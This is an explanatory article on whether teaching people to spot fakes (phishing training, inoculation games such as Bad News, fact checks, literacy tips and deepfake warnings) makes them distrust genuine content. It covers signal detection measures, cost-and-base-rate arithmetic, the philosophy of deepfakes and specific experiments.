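# Does teaching people to spot deception make them distrust what is genuine? Evidence from anti-fraud training, inoculation and AI-content warnings

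## What general distrust is and how studies measure it

Schools, employers, governments and online platforms try to teach people to recognise fake news, fraudulent messages and fabricated images. Any training, warning, label or fact check with that purpose is a deception-awareness intervention. Such an intervention helps people catch fakes, but it may also make them less willing to accept things that are genuine. This side effect, called general distrust, is a reduced willingness to accept items of a particular kind, such as news headlines or emails from an employer, whether they are genuine or fake.

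In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the personnel records of federal employees, began telling about four million current and former civil servants that hackers might have their personal data. A contractor sent the notices from a generic address at its own domain and, according to the Army War College, they asked recipients to click an embedded link to register for free credit monitoring. A day after the mailing began, the Army issued a threat alert describing it as a new phishing attack, meaning a fraudulent message that imitates a trusted sender to obtain passwords or personal details. It told staff to "close the message immediately and report it as spam". Army and Air Force investigators then found that the email was real. The Intercept's *Army Thought OPM Attempt to Help Breach Victims Was a Phishing Attack* (2015) reports that the episode delayed both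 the notices and the credit monitoring by several days. The mailing to defence staff resumed on 15 June without the link, and recipients had to type the address by hand. The Department of Defense (2015) thanked its workforce for having "exercised cybersecurity best practices".

The thanks were fair, because people had applied the rule they had learned, even though it led them to misjudge a genuine notice. The Army's correction reminded readers that defence personnel are routinely told never to answer an email with personal information, and the notice came from an outside sender, contained a link and asked for personal information. Something similar happened in January 2025, when OPM tested a new mailing list by asking all civilian federal employees to reply "YES". Many of them wrote on an employee forum that they had taken the email for phishing and reported it to their IT departments, according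 to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM’s new email system sparks questions about cyber compliance* (2025).

Cases like these show that trained people sometimes reject genuine messages, but not how often. Nobody counted how many phishing emails the same habits stopped that month, or tested how untrained staff would have treated the OPM notice. To measure the effect of training, researchers need to test people on both genuine and fake items, include a comparison group, and score the answers.

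### The interventions

Inoculation, also called prebunking, exposes people to weakened examples or techniques of deception so that they resist it later, by analogy with vaccines. Its best-known forms are two browser games, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. In Bad News, the player spends about fifteen minutes as a producer of fake news and gathers followers with six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Go Viral! takes about five minutes, covers three techniques and deals only with COVID-19. Other inoculations are short videos that explain a single technique, such as the false dichotomy.

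Literacy tips are brief advice for judging content, such as to check the source. A fact check corrects a particular claim already in circulation. Fraud training teaches employees or customers to recognise scams, often with simulated phishing emails that an employer sends to its staff.

A general warning is a notice that fakes exist or may be present, without identifying which items are fake. An item label is a mark on one particular item, such as "false", "altered" or "AI-generated". The US Interior Department issued a general warning after the OPM data breach. *Cybersecurity Incident Update* (Connor, 2015) told all the department's employees not to give details about themselves or their work to anyone who contacted them unsolicited by email, post or telephone. Taken literally, that included the genuine breach notices, which OPM sent by email and first-class post.

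*Countering Misinformation*, a review, classes inoculation and literacy training as "boosting" because they aim to improve people's competence. A correct label on an item gives people all or part of the answer about whether that item is fake. A general warning neither improves competence nor identifies which items are fake, so it can help people tell fake items from genuine ones only if it makes them look harder. Otherwise, it can only make them more suspicious.

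### Authentic, accurate and human-made

"Fake" can mean inauthentic, inaccurate or AI-made. An item is authentic if nobody has fabricated or altered it, accurate if what it states is true, and human-made if no AI produced it. A real photograph of one flood posted as a picture of another is authentic but misleading. A chart that an AI program draws from correct figures is accurate but not human-made, and a letter forged by hand is human-made but not authentic. The staff who reported the OPM notice doubted who had sent it but did not dispute its content.

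Many experiments measure one property and draw conclusions about another. In the studies of Bad News that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, players rated how *reliable* each news item was, from 1 to 7. In the study of Go Viral!, they rated how *manipulative* it was. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treat both scales as measures of how well people tell true news from fake, but a true headline can be manipulative. For example, a charity appeal that plays on fear may have all its figures right. A player who gives it a worse rating after spending five minutes on fearmongering techniques has not misjudged its truth. Some of what looks like distrust of true news in such data may therefore be a correct judgement about its tone.

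Studies also differ in the items they use. For one large Bad News study, the researchers wrote the false items themselves and based the true ones on real news events. The Go Viral! study took its false items from fact-checking websites, so they had already circulated among real readers. Studies of AI labels differ even more, because "AI-generated" describes how an item was made rather than whether it is true. A reader who doubts an item's facts because of the label is making an inference that may or may not be sound.

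### Separating skill from suspicion

If two people see the same ten true and ten false headlines, and one believes them all while the other believes none, each gets ten right. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) makes this point against the common practice of counting correct answers. It instead uses signal detection theory, a method from perception research that Batailler, Brannon and colleagues applied to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

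The theory assumes that every item gives the reader some amount of felt evidence that it is true. True items give more on average, but the amounts vary, so true and false items form two overlapping bell curves on the same scale. The reader accepts every item whose evidence reaches a cut-off, called the response criterion. The distance between the curves is called discrimination, and it can change independently of the cut-off.

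Two shares are enough to estimate both: the share of true items a person accepts and the share of false items the same person accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 30% about −0.52. Then

d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true items accepted) + z(share of false items accepted)]

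A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing. Someone who accepts 99% of true items and 1% of false ones has a d′ of 4.65. A perfect score gives an infinite d′, so researchers slightly adjust shares of 0% and 100% before calculating it. When c is 0, the person rejects true items as often as they accept false ones. When c is positive, they reject true items more often than they accept false ones. Most people seem to lean that way before any training. Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* and found that participants were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news.

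The vocabulary is treacherous, because papers disagree about whether "true" or "fake" is the signal that the reader is trying to detect.

| What the person does | Name if "true" is the signal | Name if "fake" is the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts a true item | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Rejects a true item (wrongful rejection) | Miss | False alarm |
| Accepts a false item (wrongful acceptance) | False alarm | Miss |
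| Rejects a false item | Correct rejection | Hit |

Batailler and colleagues use both conventions in a single article. They first use "false alarm" for a real news article classified as fake, and two pages later for a fake article classified as real. Switching conventions reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged, so a reader who misses the switch will mistake growing scepticism for growing credulity. The formulas above treat "true" as the signal, so a rise in c means more scepticism. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the registered plan for a large reanalysis of misinformation experiments, uses the same convention.

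### Two trainings that look alike

Suppose a person accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones. Then d′ is about 1.05 (0.524 + 0.524) and c is 0. Training X makes this person more demanding but no better at telling true from false, so c rises to 0.3 and d′ doesn't change. Training Y improves discrimination, raising d′ to 1.4 and leaving c at 0. Running the formulas backwards gives the shares of true and false items the person would accept after each training.

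| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After training X | 59% | 20% | 1.05 | 0.3 |
| After training Y | 76% | 24% | 1.4 | 0 |

A researcher who scores only the false items will report two successes, and will rank X above Y, since X cut wrongful acceptances by ten percentage points and Y by six. The column for true items reverses the verdict. Out of 100 true and 100 false items, X stops ten more fakes and throws out eleven more genuine items, so the person ends up making slightly more mistakes than before. Y reduces both kinds. (X could still be the better choice where fakes are common or very costly, but that is a question of base rates and stakes, and has nothing to do with whether the person has learned to tell fakes apart.)

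Guay, Berinsky and colleagues point out in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (2023) that many studies ask only about false content. These studies cannot distinguish people who are good at spotting falsehoods from people who distrust news in general. Some tests of inoculation videos have the same flaw. Viewers saw statements that used a manipulative technique and picked its name from a list. Because every statement was manipulative, the tests could not measure whether viewers had begun to see manipulation where there was none.

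### ROC curves and the trouble with average ratings

Most experiments ask for a rating, often from 1 to 7, instead of a yes or no. A seven-point scale has six possible cut-offs between rejection and acceptance, so it gives six pairs of acceptance rates where a yes-or-no question gives one. The researcher first counts only ratings of 7 as acceptance and records the share of true items and the share of false items accepted. The researcher then repeats this for ratings of 6 and above, 5 and above, and so on down to 2 and above. Each cut-off gives a point on a graph, with the share of false items accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of true items accepted on the vertical. The line joining these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

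Guessing gives a straight diagonal, and the better the discrimination, the further the curve bows above it. In the example, the person before training (30% and 70%) and the same person after training X (20% and 59%) are at different points on the same curve, while training Y moves them to a higher one. Researchers summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Unlike d′, it does not assume that both bell curves are equally wide. If their widths differ, a change of criterion alone will alter d′.

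Researchers usually take a simpler approach, subtracting the mean rating of false items from the mean rating of true items and calling the result discernment. Guay and colleagues recommend studying discernment and describe this subtraction as the typical way to measure it. It improves on scoring false items alone because it includes the true items. But Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, showed that the score can change even when discrimination has not.

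Their explanation begins with marking essays. Higham had moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, and had to re-mark a whole batch downwards. Good essays still seemed good to him and poor ones poor. Only the marks had changed. Ratings of headlines can shift in the same way, and one might hope that such a shift would cancel out when one mean is subtracted from the other. It does not. Higham and colleagues modelled a reader for whom true and false items always lie one standard deviation apart, and varied only the placement of the six cut-offs:

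| How the reader uses the scale | Mean for true items | Mean for false items | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreads ratings over all seven points | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 |
| Demands more evidence for every rating | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 |
| Gives mostly 1s and 7s, no leaning either way | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 |

Discrimination is the same in all three rows, but the difference in the last row is more than twice the difference in the first. AUC varies by only 0.019 across the three rows.

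This is because a mean rating on a 1–7 scale equals 1, plus the share of items rated 2 or higher, plus the share rated 3 or higher, and so on up to 7. The difference between the mean ratings of true and false items is therefore the sum of six gaps, one for each cut-off. Each gap is the share of true items above the cut-off minus the share of false items above it. In this model a gap is widest, at 0.38, where the two bell curves cross, and it shrinks towards zero at the extremes. The reader who spreads the cut-offs evenly has two gaps of about 0.34, two of 0.14 and two of 0.02, which add up to 1. A reader who places all six cut-offs near the crossing point has six wide gaps, and so a larger difference between the means.

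Yes-or-no answers can mislead in the same way. A fairly skilled but trusting person, with a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5, accepts 93% of true items and 31% of false ones. If c rises to 0 and d′ stays the same, the shares become 84% and 16%. The person is no better at telling true items from false ones, but belief in false items has fallen by fifteen points and belief in true items by nine, which looks like the result of training with a mostly specific effect. Guay and colleagues advise looking at true and false items separately after computing the difference. That would expose the nine-point loss, but not that the whole change came from a stricter criterion.

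Higham and colleagues found this problem in a published Bad News experiment, where the difference score had improved but AUC had not. AUC is itself imprecise when people rate very few items. In the large Bad News study, each player rated two true and three false items, which gives only six pairs to compare, so individual scores are crude and only the average over thousands of players means much. Studies that use signal detection also disagree. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, found better discrimination without added response bias, while Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had found roughly the reverse.

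### What a stricter criterion does and does not mean

Even a sound estimate of c does not show why response bias rose. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that the person may demand more evidence than before, or that every item, true and false alike, may now seem less convincing. Moving the cut-off to the right produces the same answers as moving both curves to the left. Which explanation is right would matter to anyone trying to undo the effect, because someone who had only become stricter could relax on request more easily than someone to whom everything looked dubious.

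An average c also doesn't show which claims people distrust. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, note that people have a lower threshold for accepting claims that fit their views than claims that do not. They propose measuring c separately for the two. An intervention that made Democrats doubt only pro-Republican news, and Republicans only pro-Democratic news, would raise the overall c without producing general distrust in any ordinary sense. The gaming studies did not vary whether items matched the player's politics, so their data cannot rule this out.

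"Distrust" in these studies can mean lower ratings of test items, lower trust in institutions such as the press or a government agency, or changes in behaviour, such as sharing less, ignoring messages or reporting them. Most of the evidence concerns ratings, although the worry is mainly about institutions and behaviour outside the experiment. For instance, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, used online survey experiments to study what they present as a possible unintended consequence for democracy.

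Ratings are a poor guide to behaviour even within one experiment. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American partisans were quite good at judging whether political claims were true or false. When asked which claims they would share, they distinguished true from false no better than chance, although they were much more reluctant to share a claim than to call it true. An intervention could therefore change people's truth ratings without changing what they would share, or the reverse.

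Trust in institutions is another separate matter. A soldier who reported the OPM email may have trusted OPM completely and doubted only that OPM had written it. To find out, someone would have had to ask soldiers, both before and after the email, how much they trusted the agency.

Workplace phishing programmes do record behaviour, which is their great strength. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and its case for counting how many people give away their credentials and how many report the message, as well as how many click. These additional counts measure protection better, but every message in a simulated attack is fake, so a workforce that reported all its email, including genuine OPM notices, would get a perfect score.

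## When added suspicion costs more than it saves

How suspicious a person should be depends on how common fakes are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Signal detection theory combines the two in a single rule. Accept an item when

P(evidence | genuine) / P(evidence | fake) > [P(fake) / P(genuine)] × [cost of wrongful acceptance / cost of wrongful rejection]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how often this evidence turns up in genuine items divided by how often it turns up in fakes. If 2% of a bank's real emails contain a spelling mistake and 20% of fake ones do, a spelling mistake has a ratio of 0.1, which favours "fake" by ten to one. The first bracket on the right is the odds that an item is fake before anyone looks at it. If 50 items in 1,000 are fake, a base rate of 5%, those odds are 50 to 950, or about 0.053. The second bracket compares the harm of believing a fake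 with the harm of rejecting something genuine.

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. Accepting an item does harm only if it is fake, so the expected loss is the probability that it is fake, given the evidence, times the loss from accepting a fake. Rejecting it does harm only if it is genuine, so the expected loss is the probability that it is genuine, given the evidence, times the loss from rejecting a genuine item. The person should choose the option with the smaller expected loss. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item is genuine after seeing the evidence are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Substituting this into the comparison and rearranging gives the rule.

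Suppose both mistakes do equal harm and 5% of emails are fake. The threshold is then 0.053, and the misspelt email, at 0.1, passes because the chance that it is fake is only about one in three. If believing a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a real email, the threshold rises to 0.53 and the same email fails.

### Training X where fakes are rare

Training X, the invented example that made a person stricter but no better at telling true items from false ones, looked like a roughly even trade on 100 true and 100 false items. It looks much worse when only 50 of 1,000 items are fake.

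| Per 1,000 items, 50 of them fake | Before training | After training X | After training Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes accepted | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Genuine items rejected | 285 | 391 | 230 |

Training X prevents about 5 wrongful acceptances and adds about 106 wrongful rejections, or about 22 for each fake stopped. It is worthwhile only if believing a fake does more than 22 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine item. This threshold rises to about 116 times where 1% of items are fake and falls to 1.2 times where half are. Training Y, which improved people's ability to tell fake items from genuine ones, reduces both kinds of mistake whatever the share of fakes.

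The person in the example was already fairly strict before training. With a c of 0, they accept an item whenever the evidence favours "genuine" at all. At a 5% base rate, that means treating one accepted fake as being as bad as 19 rejected genuine items. If the two mistakes are equally bad, someone with this much skill would do best to believe almost everything. They would make about 50 mistakes per 1,000 items, nearly all of them accepted fakes, compared with 300 before training.

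For fraud, by contrast, training X saves more than it wastes. Suppose that a caller claiming to be from the bank could take a pensioner's life savings of $50,000, while hanging up on a genuine caller costs the pensioner about $5 in time spent ringing the bank back. The cost ratio is 10,000. Per 1,000 calls, the training would save about $240,000 and waste about $530. Even if only one accepted fake in a hundred led to a loss, the ratio would be 100, well above the 22 needed to break even. At a ratio of 10,000, the rule puts the threshold for trusting a caller at 526, and someone with a d′ of 1.05 will almost never get evidence that strong from a voice on the phone. Their best policy is to hang up on every such caller and ring the bank.

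Hanging up does little harm in this case because the pensioner can find out the truth by ringing the number on the back of the bank card. If they had no way to check, rejecting a genuine call would mean losing whatever it was worth. Suppose that ignoring a real fraud alert costs $200 on average. Without a way to check, training X is worthwhile only if each accepted fake costs more than about $4,400. If the person can make a reliable $5 check on every item they doubt, training X leads to about 23 extra checks for each fake stopped and is worthwhile once a fake costs more than about $116.

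Checking is the best choice whenever it costs less than both the expected loss from accepting and the expected loss from rejecting. For a call with a 5% chance of being fake, the expected loss without a check is $2,500 for accepting and $190 for rejecting. A $5 check costs much less than either, so anti-fraud training should teach people how to check as well as when to refuse.

Checks work less well for news, because a reader may scroll past hundreds of headlines in a day. Fallis, in *Seeing is not believing*, observes that people have limited time and energy, so they need some sources they can trust without much verification. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, adds that even people who know how to separate real science from fraudulent science may decide doing so is too much work, and learn nothing from either.

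### Weighing true news against false

*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) applies similar arithmetic to a simulated population of 1,000 people, a few of whom see a lot of news while most see little. The score is the number of reliable items people accept minus the number of unreliable items they accept, per 100 items seen. In the starting case, 5% of news is misinformation, and people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, so the score is 57 − 1.5 = 55.5.

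In the simulation, ending all belief in misinformation raised the score about as much as increasing acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point, from 60% to 61%. A hand calculation puts the equivalent increase at about 1.6 percentage points, because ending belief in misinformation adds 1.5 to the score and each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.95. The discrepancy probably arises because the simulation draws each person's acceptance rate at random around the average and cuts off values below zero, so some people still believe some misinformation when the average is set to zero. By either estimate, ending belief in misinformation raises the score by less than a two-percentage-point increase in acceptance of reliable news would. Training X lowers the same score by about ten points.

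The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. The studies that Acerbi and colleagues collected estimate that misinformation makes up between 0.7% and 6% of Americans' online news, 4–5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the UK. Most of these studies classify sources rather than individual stories, so they count everything from an outlet with a record of false or hyperpartisan news as misinformation but miss false stories in good newspapers. They also leave out group chats, memes and people's own posts, and they predate the wide use of AI image and text generators. The share of fakes could be very different in an email inbox or a feed of short videos.

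Other assumptions matter less. When Acerbi and colleagues assumed that people accept 90% of misinformation instead of 30%, eliminating that acceptance still did only as much good as raising acceptance of reliable news by about four percentage points. They also let each accepted item make others of its kind more common, as sharing and recommendation algorithms might. Misinformation took over only when this effect was about a hundred times stronger for misinformation than for reliable news.

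However, the score weights every item equally, and a few falsehoods might do enormous damage. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true item could counter each false one, and would be as valuable as the false one is harmful. This is reasonable for a false claim about a vaccine, where accurate reporting addresses the same decision, but much weaker for fraud. The pensioner's bank may make many genuine calls, but none is worth $50,000 unless it arrives in time to stop the transfer.

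Guay and colleagues want researchers to state such weights openly. Subtracting belief in false items from belief in true ones implies that believing a false item does as much harm as believing a true one does good. Researchers may prefer other weights, for example counting true items more heavily because people see more of them, but should commit to their choice before running the experiment so that they can't pick whichever weights make the intervention look good. Guay and colleagues also reanalysed seven studies and found that some interventions lowered ratings of true and false headlines equally. In ordinary use, such interventions would mostly reduce belief in true news, because people see more of it.

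They also point out that rejecting a true claim often means holding a false belief. Someone who dismisses accurate reports that a vaccine works may conclude that it does not. Wrongful rejection can therefore do the same kind of harm as wrongful acceptance, so giving wrongful acceptance much more weight is harder to justify for news than for fraud. Some kinds of misinformation also do more harm than others. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) suggests that claims made with no regard for truth may create fewer false beliefs than claims that mislead without being literally false, although both may increase polarisation.

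### When lower trust is a rational correction

If fakes become more common or more convincing, people should trust some items less. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos) reduce the information that videos carry. He compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes with markings like those of venomous coral snakes. Harris explains that where both kinds of snake live, a predator learns less from the markings because they no longer reliably indicate venom. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trusted video partly because it was expensive and slow to fake.

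A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a politician insulted voters at a private dinner. If it happened, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will appear. If it didn't, the chance of such a video is 0.1% when fakes are hard to make and 5% when they are easy. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 500 to 10 as fakes become easy to make. A viewer who sees the video should be 98% sure of the insult when fakes are hard to make, but only 53% sure when they are easy.

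In the second case, a viewer who is barely convinced by a genuine video has reasoned correctly. An experiment might still count the viewer's answer as a wrongful rejection, because it scores the answer only by whether that one video is genuine. So it is important to know whether a drop in trust matches a real change in the evidence.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is concerned with a wider loss. She argues that recordings keep testimony honest, sometimes by exposing a falsehood directly. President Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. More often, she thinks, people speak carefully because a recording might exist. When James Comey, the dismissed FBI director, described his private conversations with President Trump in 2017, Trump hinted that he had tapes of them,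 but later admitted that he had none. Rini argues that the exchange made Comey more credible, since he had reason to fear that tapes would expose a lie.

If people stop believing recordings, this check on speakers weakens. The decision rule omits that harm because it includes only the consequences for the person judging the item. One viewer dismissing a video changes little, but if most viewers do, a dishonest official can deny a real recording (the liar's dividend) and has less reason to tell the truth. Harris notes that people who realise this may begin to doubt testimony in general.

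Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, thinks that Rini's account exaggerates how independent recordings were before deepfakes. On Rini's view, a video lets people see an event for themselves, but deepfakes force them to trust whoever made the video, so it becomes another form of testimony and can no longer independently check what people say. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always relied on the people who make, edit and publish recordings. Photographs stayed trustworthy after digital editing became easy because professions such as journalism punish manipulation. People also misled viewers long before deepfakes by changing a video's speed or presenting old footage as new. Deepfakes make video less reliable but not useless as evidence, and witnesses can still check one another.

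Harris argues, in earlier work that Habgood-Coote discusses, that viewers can rank sources of video by reliability. Habgood-Coote points out that, on Rini's view, this concedes that videos have changed, since a viewer who relies on the source is no longer simply seeing the event. That seems right about knowledge, but ranking sources still helps viewers decide what to believe. They have more reason to trust footage from a broadcaster that would lose its reputation over a fabricated video than footage from an anonymous account. As videos become easier to fake, trust in the anonymous clip should therefore fall much more than trust in the broadcast. A warning that reduces trust in both equally reduces it too much for at least one of them.

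Some philosophers think that a genuine video might not provide knowledge even to a viewer who rightly believes it. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares deepfakes to a puzzle about a driver who sees a real barn in a region full of barn façades. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck, since they could easily have been looking at a façade. Matthews argues that one prominent theory of knowledge implies that people cannot gain knowledge from online videos for a similar reason, and considers other theories that might avoid this result. Harris goes further, arguing that fakes can threaten knowledge even where there are none, if it is probable that there are some.

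Neither argument shows that people should reject online videos. If 95 in 100 apparent barns are real, a driver caught in a storm should still head for the nearest one. Refusing to believe anything also prevents people from knowing anything because, as Harris points out, knowing something requires believing it.

### Are people already too suspicious?

More suspicion helps only people who start out too trusting. In the experiments that Pfänder and Altay pooled, participants leaned towards rejecting news by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, which is small compared with the average gap of 1.12 between their ratings of true and false news. About a third of the estimates showed either no lean or a lean towards accepting news. Among participants whose individual ratings were available, 59% leaned towards scepticism and 35% towards credulity.

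The lean also depended on politics. Participants were clearly too sceptical of news that went against their political views, by about 0.58 standard deviations. For news that supported their views, the estimate was −0.20, a slight lean towards credulity that could be due to chance. In *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng likewise reject the idea that gullibility is the main source of inaccurate beliefs. According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, they hold that partisan bias more often makes people doubt unwelcome truths than believe welcome falsehoods. They add that reducing this kind of doubt probably requires different interventions from those that reduce gullibility. A general lesson in scepticism would push people towards more of this doubt.

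These findings are about news. Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that in some areas people accept false information because their threshold for believing it is too low, so a stricter threshold could help there even if people got no better at telling true from false. Requests for money may be one of those areas, since someone slightly too sceptical about headlines might still be far too trusting when their savings are at risk.

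A slight tendency to reject news items can have large effects because most of them are true. Acerbi and colleagues assume that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. If 5% of items are misinformation, people then wrongly reject 380 of every 1,000 items and wrongly accept 15. But these acceptance rates come from experiments in which, according to *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (2022), the appendix to the model, researchers mostly picked the headlines by hand and some headlines were quite old.

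### Tests in which half the items are fake

Experiments often show participants as many false items as true ones. A participant who notices this should demand more evidence than usual before trusting an item. If trusting a false item is as harmful as doubting a true one, the threshold in the decision rule is 1 when half the items are false, compared with 0.053 when 5% are. Some of what researchers record as excessive suspicion might therefore be a sensible response to the high share of false items.

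This objection does weaken the evidence that people are too sceptical to begin with. In three of the papers that Pfänder and Altay reviewed, researchers collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, instead of taking false stories from fact-checking websites. Participants in these studies leaned towards credulity, but they were also worse at telling true from false, so the headlines may have been harder to judge. Participants don't always lean towards credulity when the stories are fresh. Godel and colleagues, whose results appear in the appendix by Acerbi and colleagues, used an algorithm to select popular stories from low-quality sources and had people rate them within 72 hours of publication. Participants accepted 57% of the true stories and 37% of the false ones, so they still rejected true stories slightly more often than they accepted false ones.

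The objection is much weaker against experiments that randomly assign people to training. Trained and untrained participants see the same mixture of items, so the mixture alone cannot explain why the trained group rejects more. The mixture could still contribute if the training makes people more alert to it or suggests that fakes are everywhere. Altay and Acerbi (2023) suggest that alarmist accounts of misinformation could make it seem more common, and so reduce trust in the media and the sharing of reliable news. However, they say researchers have yet to show that such accounts do make misinformation seem more common.

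A test with equal numbers of true and false items also makes suspicion look less harmful than it is, as the figures for training X show. Researchers can correct for this by reporting acceptance rates for true and false items separately and applying them to a realistic base rate. This method gives the figure of 106 extra wrongful rejections, which assumes that people are as strict in daily life as in the test. If they are less strict when fakes are rare, the figure is too high.

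An experiment could settle this by varying both the training and the share of fakes, for example between 5% and 50%, and measuring whether trained people become less suspicious when fakes are rare, to the same degree as untrained people. At 5%, a participant would have to judge 100 items to see five fakes, so the study would need either long sessions or many participants.

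## Single experiments on games, literacy tips and fact checks

Between August and October 2022, Hoes and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two social media posts each, then asked them how accurate several true and false claims were. They wanted to know whether the usual remedies for misinformation also make people doubt true claims, and whether different wording would prevent this.

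The posts appeared on a mock Facebook page. Hoes and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of six treatments, arranged in three pairs. In each pair, one treatment copied current practice and the other changed one element that they suspected of spreading distrust. One fact check drew attention to the politician who had made a false claim, and the other to the claim itself. One set of tips explained how to spot fake news, and the other how to spot biased news. One news post described misinformation as a problem, and the other added that it is not widespread. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate), and said how much they trusted seven institutions, including journalists, scientists and the government.

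The table shows how much each group differed from the control group, in points on the four-point scale. "None" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Treatment | Belief in false claims, US | Scepticism of true claims, US | Belief in false claims, Poland | Scepticism of true claims, Poland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact check, focus on who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | none |
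| Fact check, focus on the claim | −0.37 | none | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | none | none | none |
| Tips for spotting biased news | none | +0.10 | none | +0.16 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | none | +0.13 |
| News coverage adding that it is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 | none | +0.14 |

In Hong Kong no treatment had a significant effect on either kind of claim, although the estimates were mostly in the same direction. Hoes and colleagues offer two possible explanations, both guesses made after the fact. The Hong Kong sample was younger, with 9% of participants aged 55 or over against about a third elsewhere, and political opinion there may be unusually settled.

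Hoes and colleagues write in their abstract that all the interventions reduced belief in false information and also damaged the credibility of true information. In the results for each country, however, three of the six treatments had both effects in the United States, one did in Poland, and none did in Hong Kong. The table also doesn't show which wording is safest. Focusing on the politician significantly raised scepticism in the United States but not in Poland, while focusing on the claim did so in Poland but not in the United States, and the two versions of each treatment almost never differed significantly. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had understood the point of the posts, although the results were the same among those who passed.

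Some of the American results are also weak. Testing six treatments at once makes a false positive more likely. After a simple correction (dividing the usual 5% threshold by six), only one of the four American increases in scepticism would remain statistically significant, and that one barely. All four Polish increases would remain significant. So the side effect is probably real but small, at between 0.15 and 0.2 standard deviations in the United States.

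A small effect on true claims can outweigh a larger one on false claims if most of the claims people meet are true. The American fact check that focused on the politician lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11. If 5% of the claims a person meets are false and both shifts matter equally, the loss on true claims is nearly six times the gain on false ones. The loss and gain are equal when about 23% of claims are false. These comparisons assume that the suspicion lasts and spreads to everything the person reads.

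When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects, both useful and harmful, had disappeared. Most treatments had also left trust in institutions unchanged in all three countries. Participants saw only two posts, once each. The effects might not fade in someone who sees such posts every day, but the experiment provides no evidence about that.

Hoes and colleagues compared mean ratings and did not use signal detection theory. At a reviewer's request, they also measured discernment by subtracting the ratings of false claims from those of true ones. Only the two fact checks improved discernment in the United States. Nothing improved it in Poland, and the news coverage without context made it worse. This difference in ratings can change just because people use the rating scale differently, so these results cannot show whether participants demanded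 more evidence or became better or worse at judging it.

### The Bad News game

Researchers have argued longest about Bad News, a browser game in which the player produces fake news. The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed it at Cambridge with the Dutch media platform DROG. More than a million people have played it, according to *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), and it is available in over 20 languages.

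The player sets up a news site, sees posts that look like tweets, and chooses what to publish. Displays show the number of followers and how credible they find the site. Each of the six levels covers one technique: impersonating someone through a fake account, stirring up emotion, polarising an audience, spreading a conspiracy theory, discrediting opponents, or trolling. Choices that use the technique win followers, and the game steers players who hesitate back towards it. Completing a level earns a badge. Using the techniques is meant to help players recognise them later.

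In early tests of the game Bad News, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing than before. In one test, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had participants rate 18 false tweets and three true ones, but left the true ones out of their article. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment with 24 false tweets and eight true ones. Four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each ran their own version, with 353 student participants in all. About half played Bad News and the rest played Tetris, and everyone rated the same tweets before and after.

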